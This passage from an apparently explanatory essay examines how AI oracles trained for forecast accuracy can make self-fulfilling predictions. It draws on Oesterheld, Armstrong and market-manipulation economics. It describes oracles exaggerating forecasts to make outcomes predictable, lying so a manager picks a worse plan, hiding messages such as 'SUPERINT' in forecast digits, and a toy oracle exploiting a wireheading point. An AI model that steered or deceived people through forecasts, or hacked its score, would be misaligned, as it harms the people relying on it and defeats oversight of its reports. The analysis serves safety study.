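| 0.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 186 |
| 0.999 | 1,806 |

If the slope is exactly 1, the profit is always 1.8 above the prediction, so no prediction is correct. The same is true of the generous donor who has unlimited money.

The donor with a target of £0 has a slope of 0.999, and announcing his baseline shifts his gift by £1,000. The limit is therefore £1,000 divided by 0.001, or £1,000,000. This limit is valid but excludes nothing, because it allows any gift from £0 to £2,000,000. For the donor who always subtracts £1, the slope is 1 wherever he can subtract the full £1, so the formula gives no limit.

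Oesterheld and colleagues construct a similar case with probabilities. The only correct forecast is 80%, and below that, each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true probability by 0.97 points. If the oracle announces 10%, the true probability becomes 12.1%. Most people would call that an excellent forecast, though it is 70 points below the correct one. If the probability without any forecast were also 10%, an oracle required to be exactly right would raise it to 80% to remove an error of about two points.

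Slopes close to 1 also make the limit hard to use, because a small error in estimating the slope causes a very large error in the limit. In the company example, a slope of 0.98 puts the correct prediction at 96, and a slope of 0.99 puts it at 186. Telling these two reactions apart would take a lot of data.

If the slope exceeds 1 anywhere, even a d of zero does not guarantee that a correct prediction is close to the baseline. Suppose the bank in the newspaper example has a 10% baseline chance of a run. Announcing 10% leaves the chance at 10%, so the baseline is a correct forecast. But 90% is also a correct forecast, because announcing it raises the chance to 90%.

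### Ordinary reactions are usually weak

Real donors do not behave like the ones in these examples. A large donation normally serves some purpose, such as supporting a cause or improving a company's reputation, and follows a long process involving several people. Those people are unlikely to cancel the donation because of a forecast, and no donor can give more money than they have. Self-fulfilling predictions do happen, notably in politics, but mostly where the result was already close. Correct predictions about ordinary matters are therefore probably not far from what would otherwise have happened.

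The limit d/(1 − L) shows when this reassurance is justified. If people's plans hardly depend on the forecast, both d and L are small. With a slope L of 0.1 and a shift d of 1% when the oracle announces the baseline, the correct prediction is within about 1.1% of the baseline. A small d alone is not enough, however. The donor with a target of £0 shifts his gift by only 0.1% when the charity announces the baseline, which looks like a weak reaction. But his gift changes almost pound for pound with the prediction, so the correct prediction can still be far from the baseline. To show that a reaction is weak, one would have to announce different predictions and measure how much the outcome changed.

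Even when a correct prediction is close to what would otherwise have happened, the difference can matter a lot to people, as it can in a close election. Suppose a candidate in a two-way race would have won 49.9% of the vote without a forecast, a forecast of 49.9% raises this to 50.1%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the candidate's vote. The correct forecast is then about 50.2%, which is only about 0.3 percentage points above the result without a forecast, but the candidate now wins instead of losing.

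The answers to some questions provoke strong reactions. If an oracle with a good reputation names the most undervalued share on an exchange, investors will buy it, and the price may rise until the share is no longer undervalued. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) distinguishes a recognised oracle with significant influence on the market from an ordinary investment manager, and asks how likely such an oracle's predictions are to be self-defeating rather than self-fulfilling.

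The slope also has to stay low for every prediction the oracle might consider, including ones that nobody has ever announced. Past forecasts show how people respond to fairly normal numbers, which is weak evidence of how they would respond to extreme ones. A company's owners may barely react when a forecast of next year's profit rises from £100,000 to £105,000, but they might change their plans entirely if a trusted oracle predicted zero, or a hundred times the usual profit.

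## Which prediction an accuracy score rewards

Training an oracle for accuracy requires a rule that scores each forecast against its outcome. If people react to the forecasts, the forecast with the highest expected score is often incorrect, even when the question has exactly one correct answer.

### Why honest forecasts normally score best

For a yes/no question, let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. With two possible outcomes, the quadratic score of a forecast p is

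1 − 2(p − y)².

A forecast of 90% earns 0.98 if the event happens and −0.62 if it does not. The Brier score, another common measure, uses the same squared error and ranks forecasts in the same order. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 90% earns −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it does not. Developers train large language models to minimize the negative of this score.

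Both are *strictly proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the highest expected score by announcing the probability it believes, and a lower one by announcing anything else. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the score were the probability given to the actual outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.58 for announcing 70% and 0.70 for announcing 100%.

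To see why the quadratic score rewards honesty, suppose the event has probability q. The expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

(q − p)² + q(1 − q).

The term (q − p)² measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The term q(1 − q) is the variance of the outcome, which is largest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. If the forecast cannot affect q, the forecaster cannot change the variance and does best by setting p equal to q.

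The argument fails without that condition. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that most work on scoring rules assumes it, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. When people react, q becomes f(p), and the expected squared error is

(f(p) − p)² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The forecast now affects the variance too, so a forecaster can improve its score by describing the outcome more accurately or by making the outcome easier to predict. A *performatively optimal* prediction has the best expected score when both effects count. The same split holds for numerical predictions such as travel times, with the variance of the outcome after the announcement in place of f(p)(1 − f(p)).

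### A preference for predictable outcomes

When a prediction is self-confirming, its expected squared error equals the variance of the outcome. Suppose people go to a street festival only if they expect a crowd. If the oracle forecast 200 visitors, attendance would average 200, with a standard deviation of 20. If it forecast 5,000, attendance would average 5,000, with a standard deviation of 500. The expected squared errors are 400 and 250,000, so an oracle that minimised squared error would forecast 200 visitors, even though its objective places no value on low attendance itself.

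*Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives a similar example with probabilities. If announcing an 80% chance of an event would make the chance 80%, and announcing 30% would make it 30%, an oracle that maximises its expected score announces 80%, because the outcome would then be closer to certain. An oracle that only reported its honest estimates would have no reason to prefer either answer. Rewarding accuracy removes the discretion that worries Heitzig, but the oracle then chooses by certainty, which may have nothing to do with what people want.

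The newspaper's forecasts of a bank run show this well. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct in that example. Applying the quadratic score to the reaction function that Oesterheld and colleagues use gives these results, including some for incorrect forecasts:

| Announced chance of a run | Chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
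| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same score, because a run that is 90% likely is as predictable as one that is 10% likely. The oracle earns its highest score by forecasting that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely. Compared with the correct forecast of 90%, this forecast's inaccuracy adds about 0.003 to the expected squared error, but the lower variance of the outcome subtracts about 0.039.

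Depositors would much prefer the forecast of 3%. It scores lower only because announcing 100% brings the probability to within 5.4 percentage points of 100%, while forecasts near zero leave it about 8 points above zero. Slightly different numbers in the reaction function would reverse the ranking, and the oracle would then reassure depositors instead of alarming them.

Under the logarithmic score, the best forecast is about 97%, which produces a run with a probability of about 94%, so the oracle still overstates the danger, though by less. It would not announce 100%, because a forecaster who calls an event certain scores minus infinity if the event doesn't happen.

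Not all proper scores favour the most predictable outcome. Suppose the newspaper adds a bonus to the oracle's score whenever a run occurs, whatever the forecast. If forecasts could not affect runs, the bonus would not change which forecast was best, so the score would still be proper. But if forecasts can cause runs, the bonus rewards the oracle for causing them. With a large enough bonus, the oracle would choose the correct forecast with the highest chance of a run, however unpredictable the outcome.

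Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper score, including lopsided ones like this, a correct answer that is a weighted average of other correct answers cannot score best among them. For a yes/no question, the best-scoring correct answer is therefore always the lowest or the highest, so in the bank example it can never be 60%.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* takes the concern about predictability further, arguing that because life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or a hostile superintelligence is in control. This is speculation about a very powerful system. A score on one yes/no question only rewards making that event predictable. The argument is stronger for an oracle rewarded for its total accuracy across many questions, since it would gain from making many things predictable at once.

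### Misreporting when only one answer is correct

A single correct answer leaves the oracle nothing to choose among, so one might expect it to report that answer. Suppose an oracle forecasts whether a charity appeal will reach its target, and people give a little more readily if they expect it to succeed. The reaction is

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7).

The slope is 0.2 and the only correct forecast is 70%. The expected squared error simplifies to p² + f(p)(1 − 2p). Substituting f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p gives

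0.6p² − 0.92p + 0.56.

The derivative is 1.2p − 0.92, which is zero when p is about 0.767. The best-scoring forecast is therefore about 77%, which gives the appeal about a 71% chance of success. By the oracle's own model, this forecast is more than five points too high, but its expected squared error is 0.2073, lower than the 0.21 for the correct forecast.

A small exaggeration of the correct forecast adds very little error. If the oracle announces 71% instead of 70%, the true probability rises to 70.2%. The forecast is then 0.8 percentage points too high, which adds 0.000064 to the expected squared error. The variance of the outcome falls by about 0.0008, more than twelve times as much. The penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, while the benefit of a more predictable outcome grows roughly in proportion to the exaggeration, so the benefit is larger when the exaggeration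 is small.

The same calculation works for any smooth reaction. If the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of the expected squared error must be zero there, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction at p. With a positive slope, the oracle exaggerates in the direction of whichever outcome is more likely. With a negative slope, it understates. If the slope in the charity example were −0.5, perhaps because donors relax when they think the target is safe, the best-scoring forecast would be 65%. That would raise the true probability to 72.5%.

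The table shows the best-scoring forecast for other positive slopes, with 70% as the only correct answer in each case.

| Slope | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.3% |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82.0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 88.0% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 94.0% |

The forecast reaches 100% when the slope is 0.375 and stays there at steeper slopes, so the error shrinks as people follow the forecast more closely. A small error therefore doesn't mean that the oracle has little influence. With a slope of 0.8, the forecast is six points from the truth, but it has raised the probability to 24 points above the one correct answer.

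### How general is the problem?

Oesterheld and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that no strictly proper score removes the incentive for every reaction. For any such score and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction for which that probability is the only correct forecast but another forecast scores higher. The slope of the reaction in their construction stays below 1, so people dampen the effect of the forecast instead of amplifying it.

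The proof starts from a world in which every forecast comes true, but some forecasts score better than others because they produce more extreme outcomes. It then shifts the outcome slightly towards one chosen probability, so that only a forecast of that probability remains correct. If the shift is small enough, any forecast that scored better than the chosen one before still does, although it is now slightly wrong.

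For example, suppose the chosen probability is 50% and the event's actual probability is 5% of the way from the forecast to the chosen probability. Forecasting 100% makes the actual probability 97.5%, so the expected squared error is 0.025. The only correct forecast is 50%, and an oracle that honestly gives it has an expected squared error of 0.25, which is ten times as large.

Theorem 2 in the same paper shows that, under certain conditions, the case in Proposition 1 is not a rare exception. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both correct and performatively optimal.

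The charity example shows why. A tiny change to a correct forecast has no first-order effect on accuracy, so the forecast can be optimal only if the change also has no first-order effect on predictability. For the quadratic score, this requires either the curve's slope at that forecast to be exactly zero or the forecast to be exactly 50%. A random smooth curve has no chance of meeting either condition.

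The theorem doesn't establish how large the misreport is, and it may be negligible. Its assumption of randomness excludes many ordinary questions. For example, an honest eclipse forecast still scores best. The theorem applies to questions where people react, at least slightly, to predictions near the correct answer. It also doesn't cover forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, which can be both correct and optimal.

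The charity example has only one correct answer, so "self-fulfilling prophecy" may sound like the wrong name for the problem. One could follow Merton and reserve the phrase for questions with at least two correct or nearly correct answers, where a different forecast could also have come true. That definition would be narrower than f(p) = p and closer to ordinary usage. Questions with one correct answer are also probably safer, because an honest oracle has no choice about which answer to give.

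Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that if an oracle reports correct answers, people could restrict it to questions with a single, desirable correct answer. But an oracle that maximises a proper score may not report correct answers. A question with only one correct answer can also still lead to a harmful outcome, as in the example of the donor, where the only correct prediction was £0.

### How large the errors can be

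By Theorem 3, the inaccuracy of a performatively optimal forecast is at most the strength of the reaction multiplied by a ratio that depends on the score. For any strictly proper score, the expected score of a correct forecast, plotted against the probability of the event, is a curve that bends upwards. The ratio is the steepness of this curve divided by its curvature. The steepness measures how much the forecaster gains when the outcome becomes more extreme, and the curvature measures how heavily the score penalises a false report.

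For the quadratic score and a yes/no question, the ratio is the distance between the forecast and 50%. The error is therefore at most the slope times that distance, which is never more than half the slope. In the charity example, this limit is 0.2 × 26.7 points, or 5.3 points, which equals the actual error. Under the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 0.22 times the slope. With a slope of 0.1, the largest possible error is 5 points under the quadratic score and about 2.2 points under the logarithmic score.

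Dividing this limit by 1 minus the maximum slope, as before, gives Theorem 4's limit on the distance from the correct answer. In the earlier example, where the correct forecast is 80% and the slope below it is 0.97, a forecast of 0% gets the highest quadratic score, and making that forecast gives the event a probability of 2.4%.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using the quadratic score, to see how large the errors are outside the worst case. For each of 1,000 simulated worlds, they randomly drew five probability distributions, one for the world's reaction to each outcome the oracle might announce as certain. The reaction to a less certain forecast was a mixture of the five, weighted by the forecast's probabilities. They stopped the calculation in 52 worlds after two minutes, which left 948.

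The mean inaccuracy was 0.100, and the mean distance from the correct forecast was 0.152. Both are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. For example, an oracle that puts about 7 percentage points too much on one outcome and 7 too little on another has an error of 0.1. Half of the inaccuracies were below 0.076 and a quarter were above 0.138, so a minority of large inaccuracies raised the average.

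The correlation between the inaccuracy and the strength of the reaction was only 0.31. The inaccuracy correlated more closely, at 0.41, with how far the correct forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal chances. The yes/no formula makes this plausible, because an oracle gains little from shifting a probability near 50% and much more from shifting one that is already closer to 0% or 100%.

These simulations do not show how inaccurate oracles would be in practice. The five distributions in each world were unrelated, so announcing one outcome instead of another could change the future drastically. The published averages imply that the strength of the reaction averaged about 0.56, where 1 means the outcome could move as far as the forecast. Forecasts on most ordinary questions probably provoke much weaker reactions. Linear reactions also leave out cases like the bank run, where several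 forecasts are correct and the slope varies.

The simulations show that large misreports can occur without a contrived reaction function if people respond strongly. But they also assume that the oracle knows the reaction exactly and finds the best forecast, whereas a real system might miss small gains. In the charity example, misreporting lowers the expected squared error by only about 1%, which could easily be lost in the noise of training. In the bank example, announcing that a run is certain lowers the expected squared error by 40% compared with the correct forecasts of 10% and 90%, and a gain that large is much harder to miss.

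### Steering towards easier questions

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the forecast is for. The predictor that Perdomo constructed passes every test of validity but explains none of the variation in outcomes, and it has the highest expected squared error of all the available predictors. For example, if any forecast probability of a bank run became the actual probability, a forecast of 50% would be as correct as any other but would have the largest expected squared error. Perdomo takes this as a reason to doubt that matching outcomes is enough, since a predictor could do better by steering events.

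Oesterheld and colleagues judge forecasts by their honesty, so they treat the same steering as a defect. The two positions are compatible in a hospital, where everyone welcomes steering towards a predictable recovery, but they conflict in the bank example, where a forecaster gets the highest score by exaggerating and helping to cause a run.

Later work finds the same incentive when an oracle forecasts the results of several possible actions and people choose between them. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). In a business version of it, a manager adopts whichever of two plans has the higher forecast chance of success. Plan A's actual chance is 50% and plan B's is 25%, whatever the oracle announces.

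If the oracle reports both probabilities honestly, the manager chooses A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the manager chooses B. The oracle's forecast for B is correct, and its expected squared error falls to about 0.19 because B's failure is fairly predictable. Choosing B halves the chance of success, and the manager cannot discover the lie because nobody tries A. An audit comparing past forecasts with outcomes would make the oracle look honest and well calibrated.

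According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Othman and Sandholm proved an impossibility result about using such forecasts to choose the best action. Boeken and colleagues add another about eliciting correct forecasts, for worlds in which each action has fixed chances of success and the forecasts affect only which action people take. Because the chances are fixed, a correct set of forecasts always exists. But no ordinary score rewards correct forecasts in all such worlds if a slightly wrong forecast of an outcome that is easy to predict can earn more than a perfect forecast of one that is hard to predict.

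The proof uses a hypothetical case in which people take the hard-to-predict action when the forecasts are correct or nearly so, and the easy-to-predict one when the forecasts are false enough. Few people behave this way. The theorem shows that no single score works for every way people might respond, but it leaves open whether designers who know how a particular decision-maker uses forecasts could find a score that works for that person.

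## How a forecast can close a company or launch a reckless project

In most of the examples so far, people respond to a forecast by doing slightly more or less of what they were already doing. Some forecasts make them switch to a different plan. Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, gives three examples in *Predicting perverse donors*, the post that also introduced the stingy and generous donors. In all three, the owner of a company worth £1 million that makes about £100,000 a year asks a capable AI to predict next year's profit.

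Suppose the AI answers £0. The owner infers that it has foreseen a serious problem that makes his work pointless, so he gives up and invests his money elsewhere. The company folds and makes no profit, as the AI predicted. But there may never have been a problem, in which case the owner's inference was false even though the forecast was correct, and the example fits Merton's narrower definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

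Now suppose the AI answers £10 million, ten times what the whole company is worth. The owner infers that something in the company must be able to earn that much, so he carefully reviews its projects. Most are solid and dull, but one is a huge gamble with a huge possible reward. He can't see £10 million coming from anywhere else, so he cancels the other projects and puts everything into this one. The project takes off with money it would never otherwise have received. The forecast is correct only if the project, once fully funded, earns £10 million on average. If the AI had said £5 million, the owner might have chosen the same project, and the forecast would have been too low.

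Armstrong's most exotic example is a profit forecast of £192,116,518,914.20. Splitting the digits into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and replacing each number with the letter at that position in the alphabet spells SUPERINT. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, builds one, and earns exactly the predicted profit. Armstrong stresses that the AI need not be malicious. If its world model is good enough, it might find that this number would confirm itself, even if it has no goal of creating a superintelligence. The owner would have to be alert to see the message, though, because only one of the 40 ways to split the digits into letters gives SUPERINT.

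A forecast of £100,000 is also correct if the owner sees nothing odd in it and carries on as before. The question therefore has at least four correct answers, which describe a closed company, an ordinary one, a reckless one and the arrival of a superintelligence.

### Which forecast earns the best score

Armstrong doesn't compare how these forecasts would score, but the comparison matters for an oracle rewarded for accuracy. Suppose the owner's profit averages £100,000 with a standard deviation of £30,000 if he carries on, while the gamble has a 10% chance of earning £100 million and otherwise earns nothing. The gamble's average profit is then £10 million, as predicted, but the forecast is £90 million too low if the project succeeds and £10 million too high if it fails.

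| Forecast | What the owner does | Average profit | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | Closes the company | £0 | 0 |
| £100,000 | Carries on | £100,000 | 900 million |
| £10 million | Stakes everything on the gamble | £10 million | 900 trillion |

An oracle that minimises squared error would choose closure, because a closed company is perfectly predictable. The gamble's squared error is a million times larger than that of carrying on. An owner who cared only about average profit would rank the options in the opposite order, with the gamble first and closure last.

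In practice, closing a company involves costs and income, such as redundancy pay and the sale of equipment, so the profit might not be exactly zero. The oracle could allow for these by forecasting a slightly different number. That forecast would still score best as long as it was low enough to make the owner give up and the costs of closing were easier to predict than a year of trading.

Excluding closed companies from the scoring would not necessarily help. If the designers add up the errors over all companies, an excluded company adds nothing to the total, as if its forecast had been perfect. If they average the errors over the surviving companies, the oracle can still improve its average by making forecasts that close companies whose profits are hardest to predict.

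The gamble scores terribly because squared error punishes a forecast for being far from the outcome. Suppose instead that the designers use the logarithmic score, that the oracle gives a probability for every £1,000 band of profit, and that the owner responds to these forecasts with the same plans. If profits follow a bell curve, carrying on then earns an expected score of about −4.82, because the probability is spread over many bands. The gamble earns about −0.33, because it has only two possible outcomes. Even if a successful project's profit varied around £100 million with a standard deviation of £10 million, the gamble would earn about −1.39. Closure still scores best, at 0, but the oracle would now choose the gamble over an ordinary year.

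The SUPERINT forecast could match the perfect score for closure only if the superintelligence delivered the predicted profit to the penny. Because the square of £192 billion is so large, the plan would need less than about a one in 41 trillion chance of ending with no profit to have a lower expected squared error than carrying on. Armstrong requires only that the prediction be true in expectation, a far weaker condition. Training an oracle on squared error would therefore favour closing companies much more than launching wild projects, unless the oracle was almost certain of the result.

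### Why a forecast can do more than nudge

As Armstrong points out, the intuition that predictions only nudge people depends on predictions not changing behaviour much. A forecast of £10 million makes the owner look for a plan he had not seriously considered. The size of the number helps him find it, because hardly anything in the company could earn that much.

Tests with ordinary forecasts can miss the danger completely. Suppose the owner closes the company if the forecast is below £20,000, looks for a gamble if it is above £2 million, and ignores any forecast in between. Small changes to a forecast of £100,000 have no effect on the outcome, so the slope there is zero, but forecasts of £0 and £10 million would still prove correct.

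According to Armstrong, whether a purely predictive AI would give such answers depends on how well the exotic predictions confirm themselves compared with the mundane ones, and on whether the AI can explore the exotic possibilities well enough to find them.

He thinks it is very hard to tell how well such predictions confirm themselves. If every ordinary answer is slightly off, the only exactly correct prediction can be very far from all of them, as it was with the donors. He adds that almost any question seems to have an exact self-confirming answer, which leads people to build a very powerful AI that then makes the prediction true. This assumes that the new AI would have some reason to hit the predicted number. A superintelligence with other aims might ignore the owner's accounts, and the forecast would then be wrong. A mundane answer can also be exactly correct, as with the owner who ignores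 ordinary forecasts, and then exactness gives the oracle no reason to prefer an exotic one.

Whether the AI can find such predictions depends on its design. Armstrong thinks a simple sequence predictor without a good world model might never find them, and that a system which has always given standard stock market forecasts is unlikely to suddenly produce a highly manipulative one. He worries that a system could reach such forecasts gradually. The forecast of £0 is by far the easiest to find. It needs no code or unusual project, and an oracle could learn from past cases that companies close after very bad forecasts. Armstrong expects this pattern in particular to become "quite standard".

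A message in a number can also be less conspicuous than SUPERINT. If profits vary by £30,000, an oracle can move its forecast of £100,000 up or down by as much as £500 and raise its expected squared error by less than 0.03%. That range contains about 100,000 possible forecasts to the penny, enough to encode any three-letter word. Such a message would improve the oracle's accuracy score only if it made the profit easier to predict, for instance by leading the owner to sign a fixed-price contract. Rounding the forecast to the nearest £1,000 would remove this hidden channel and barely reduce accuracy, but a rounded forecast of £0 would still close the company.

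### Closing the company can be reasonable

The owner can have good reason to close. Suppose his company is sound, but he believes that 80% of zero forecasts reflect real trouble and the other 20% concern sound companies. Carrying on would lose him £200,000 if the trouble is real and earn him £100,000 if it is not, so he would expect to lose £140,000 on average. He does better to close whenever he thinks the chance of real trouble is above one third. The more reliable the oracle has been, the more sensible it is for him to close, and once he does, nobody finds out whether the company would have survived.

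Economists have studied a similar mechanism in share prices. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) models a firm deciding whether to invest in a new project. Its managers watch the share price because traders may know something about the project that the managers don't. A speculator has such information only some of the time. The dealer who sets the price sees only the total of all orders, including those from people who trade for unrelated reasons, so he can't tell whether a sale reflects bad news.

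A speculator who knows nothing about the project can exploit this by selling borrowed shares, which he must buy back later, and then selling more to push the price down. The managers take the low price as possible evidence against the project and cancel it. On average this is the wrong decision, so the firm loses value and the speculator buys the shares back more cheaply. Everyone in the model reasons correctly from what they know. The managers respond to a misleading price because prices are informative often enough to be worth following.

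Goldstein and Guembel find that selling can be enough to make the firm cancel the project if the project didn't look very profitable to begin with, its outcome is very uncertain, or the firm expects to learn a lot from the market. By analogy, a forecast of £0 should be most dangerous for a marginal company with uncertain prospects and an owner who trusts the AI.

The manipulation works only through selling. A speculator who bought without information would push the firm into investing too much, which also lowers its value, and would be left holding the shares. So this model, like squared error, favours the cancelled project over the reckless one, but for a different reason. The speculator gains when the firm loses value, whereas an oracle rewarded for accuracy gains when the profit becomes predictable, and would choose the gamble over closure if the gamble's outcome were more certain.

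### What the owner can do about it

The owner could ask the AI for its reasons. If it answers honestly that the profit will be zero because he is about to close the company, he learns that nothing else is wrong, so he keeps the company open and the forecast turns out false. This works if the AI can explain itself and nobody rewards it for keeping the forecast true. If it is rewarded for that, it has an incentive to name a plausible problem instead, because its explanation also affects what he does. The owner is safer if he can check the stated reason against his own accounts and order book.

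Someone warned of a real problem could fix it. Levmore's essay *Capital Markets and Oracles* gives the example of a teacher who warns a student that he is likely to fail a test. The student studies harder and passes, so the warning was useful but looks wrong afterwards. Levmore notes that people may be less likely to believe the teacher next time. He thinks this can lead even excellent forecasters to depart from predictions they know to be good.

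When an AI takes into account repairs that its forecast might prompt, there may also be no correct forecast for it to give. Suppose a fault will wipe out the company's profit unless the owner spends £20,000 on fixing it, and he looks for faults only if the AI forecasts a profit below £50,000. If the forecast is below £50,000, he finds and fixes the fault and makes £80,000. If it is £50,000 or more, he leaves the fault alone and makes nothing, so every possible forecast is wrong.

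If we ignore the normal variation in profits, an oracle that still had to minimise its error would forecast just under £50,000, which would at least prompt the repair. But if the owner looked for faults only when the forecast was below £30,000, the oracle would minimise its error by forecasting £30,000, and the fault would ruin him. That forecast would be £30,000 too high, whereas any forecast low enough to alert him would be more than £50,000 too low.

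*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses the same problem for a board that uses the share price to judge its chief executive. If traders expect the board to replace a bad chief executive, the price rises to reflect the replacement. A middling price might mean that the chief executive is bad and about to be replaced, or that he is not quite bad enough to remove. In the model, a board with fairly precise information of its own can tell these cases apart and act correctly. A board with less precise information may intervene too much or too little, and one with poor information can't learn what it needs from the price.

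Bond and colleagues suggest some ways to help the board, including a separate market that pays out if the board intervenes. The owner could ask for more than a single number. The answer "£80,000, after you repair a fault" can be correct even though "£80,000" alone can't, because the owner would then know to look for the fault. Levmore's teacher could similarly say that the student will pass if he studies three hours a day, although Levmore thinks predicting failure is more likely to make him work.

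The owner could also resolve, before he asks, to carry on whatever the answer is. This changes the reaction function. If his company is sound, profit averages £100,000 after any forecast, so £100,000 becomes the only correct answer and £0 no longer confirms itself. The oracle has to know about the resolution, or it may forecast £0 anyway and be wrong. The owner also has to keep his resolution, which is hard if he believes that most zero forecasts signal trouble.

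If he resolves to ignore every forecast, asking for one is rather pointless, as Heitzig would object. A better rule might be to carry on unless he can find the problem himself. If he always finds real problems, a forecast of £0 is then correct for a company with a fatal fault and incorrect for a sound one, as it should be. But with the beliefs described earlier, a fruitless search should reassure him enough to carry on only if it would have found more than seven in eight real problems. He can't check an AI's warnings this way if it is much better than he is at spotting trouble.

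If the owner resolved to do the opposite of whatever the AI predicted, he would be as unpredictable as Anna, the contrarian party guest. Even a simple deterministic machine can behave this way. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red and a green light that flashes whichever colour the predictor has not announced. The philosopher Michael Scriven raised the problem for human behaviour in 1965. An owner who behaved like the box would escape self-confirming forecasts, but the forecasts would still determine his decisions. He would have to close a healthy business whenever the AI predicted that it would do well.

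None of these resolutions binds anyone else. If the owner's bank also reads the forecast of £0 and calls in its loan, the company may fold however determined he is. Knowing that a forecast can be self-fulfilling does not help much. Levmore makes this point about a central bank that predicts a recession. A business owner who understands self-fulfilling prophecies should still hold off on building a new factory, because he can expect other people to believe the prediction.

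### A trusted oracle in the markets

Levmore's main example of an oracle is the investor Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway outperformed the market for decades. Suppose Buffett buys a share at $30 and his purchase pushes the price up to $33. Levmore argues that it can still be rational for others to follow him, even though he paid less, because he could have bought many other shares and probably expects this one to rise by much more than 10%. Their purchases push the price up further and fulfil his prediction, at least for a while. If the company's earnings then disappoint, the price falls back.

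A negative judgement can also make itself less accurate. Suppose Buffett avoids private equity funds, which buy stakes in companies that are not publicly traded, because he considers them overvalued. Some investors follow him and withdraw their money. The funds then have less to invest, so they keep only their best prospects, which raises their rate of return. If a fund could choose among ten companies with returns of 20%, 18% and so on down to 2%, investing equally in all ten would earn 11%. With half the money, it could invest in the best five and earn 16%.

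The announcement itself then makes Buffett right if he meant that the value of private equity firms would fall, but wrong if he meant that their investments would earn poor returns. Anyone who consults an oracle about a market would therefore need to choose carefully which quantity to ask about, and over what period. In Armstrong's example, closing the company settles its profit for next year and every year after, so no later recovery can discredit the forecast.

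Levmore calls his claims about private equity "theoretical and suggestive". He doubts that anyone could test them properly, because many other things affect returns and the risk of young companies is hard to measure. The argument also depends on the funds being good at ranking their prospects. If they chose at random, losing half their money would not improve their average return.

He expects the effect to fade with repetition. Investors who have seen the oracle's warnings raise returns several times will start buying after each warning, until the oracle and the market are both right. But he adds that people need enough similar events to learn from, which an owner who closes his only company won't have.

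## How a predictor learns to make self-confirming predictions

Armstrong's profit forecasts assume an AI that can find self-confirming answers. Whether a real system would give such answers depends on how it learns, especially on whether its training rewards it for its effect on people. In 2019, Armstrong compared several ways of learning in a small simulation.

### Three oracles in a toy world

In each round, the oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, and the world then produces an outcome. The oracle's loss is the squared difference between the two. The average outcome is:

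- 2x + 2 when x is below −1
- x + 1 when x is between −1 and 1
- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 when x is above 1

The standard deviation of individual outcomes around this average is 0 for announcements of −2.5 or less, 1 for announcements between −2.5 and 1, and x for announcements above 1.

Two predictions are self-confirming: −2, with an expected loss of 1, and 4, with an expected loss of 16. The slope at −2 is 2, so an announcement slightly away from −2 produces an outcome twice as far from −2. The slope at 4 is −5/6, so an announcement near 4 produces an outcome a little closer to 4. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss is zero. It represents what AI researchers call *wireheading*, which means cheating, such as by hacking the scoring system or tricking the person who asks.

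His first oracle doesn't account for its own influence. It starts by announcing a random number, and in every later round it announces the average of the outcomes it has seen. Over 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, it ended at 4 in 69.3% of runs and got stuck at −5 in the other 30.7%.

The random starting point largely explains this split. When the announcement is below −2, outcomes tend to be lower than the announcement and reduce the average, while between −2 and 4 they tend to be higher and raise it. The interval from −5 to −2 is 30% of the range, so about 30% of runs start there. Chance outcomes can move a run across −2 in its first few rounds, but crossings in the two directions seem to have roughly cancelled out.

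When the oracle announces −5, the outcome is −8, so the prediction is wrong. The oracle stops at −5 only because it isn't allowed to announce anything lower. Its loss is 9 at −5 and 16 at 4, and in both cases the loss was lower in its early rounds than after it settled.

The second oracle takes into account that its announcements affect the outcome, but it considers only the 11 whole numbers. It tries each in turn over 1,000 rounds, then sticks with whichever had the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in 49.7%. Both have an expected loss of 1, but for different reasons. When the oracle announces −2, the outcome varies but averages −2. Announcing −3 always produces −4, so in about half the runs the oracle settled on a prediction that was wrong every time.

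The third oracle works the same way with 101 values, spaced 0.1 apart. It finds that −2.5 has a loss of only 0.25, but it also finds the cheating point at 2.5 and announces only that value from then on.

| Oracle | Where it ends | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Averages past outcomes | 4 or −5 | 16 or 9 |
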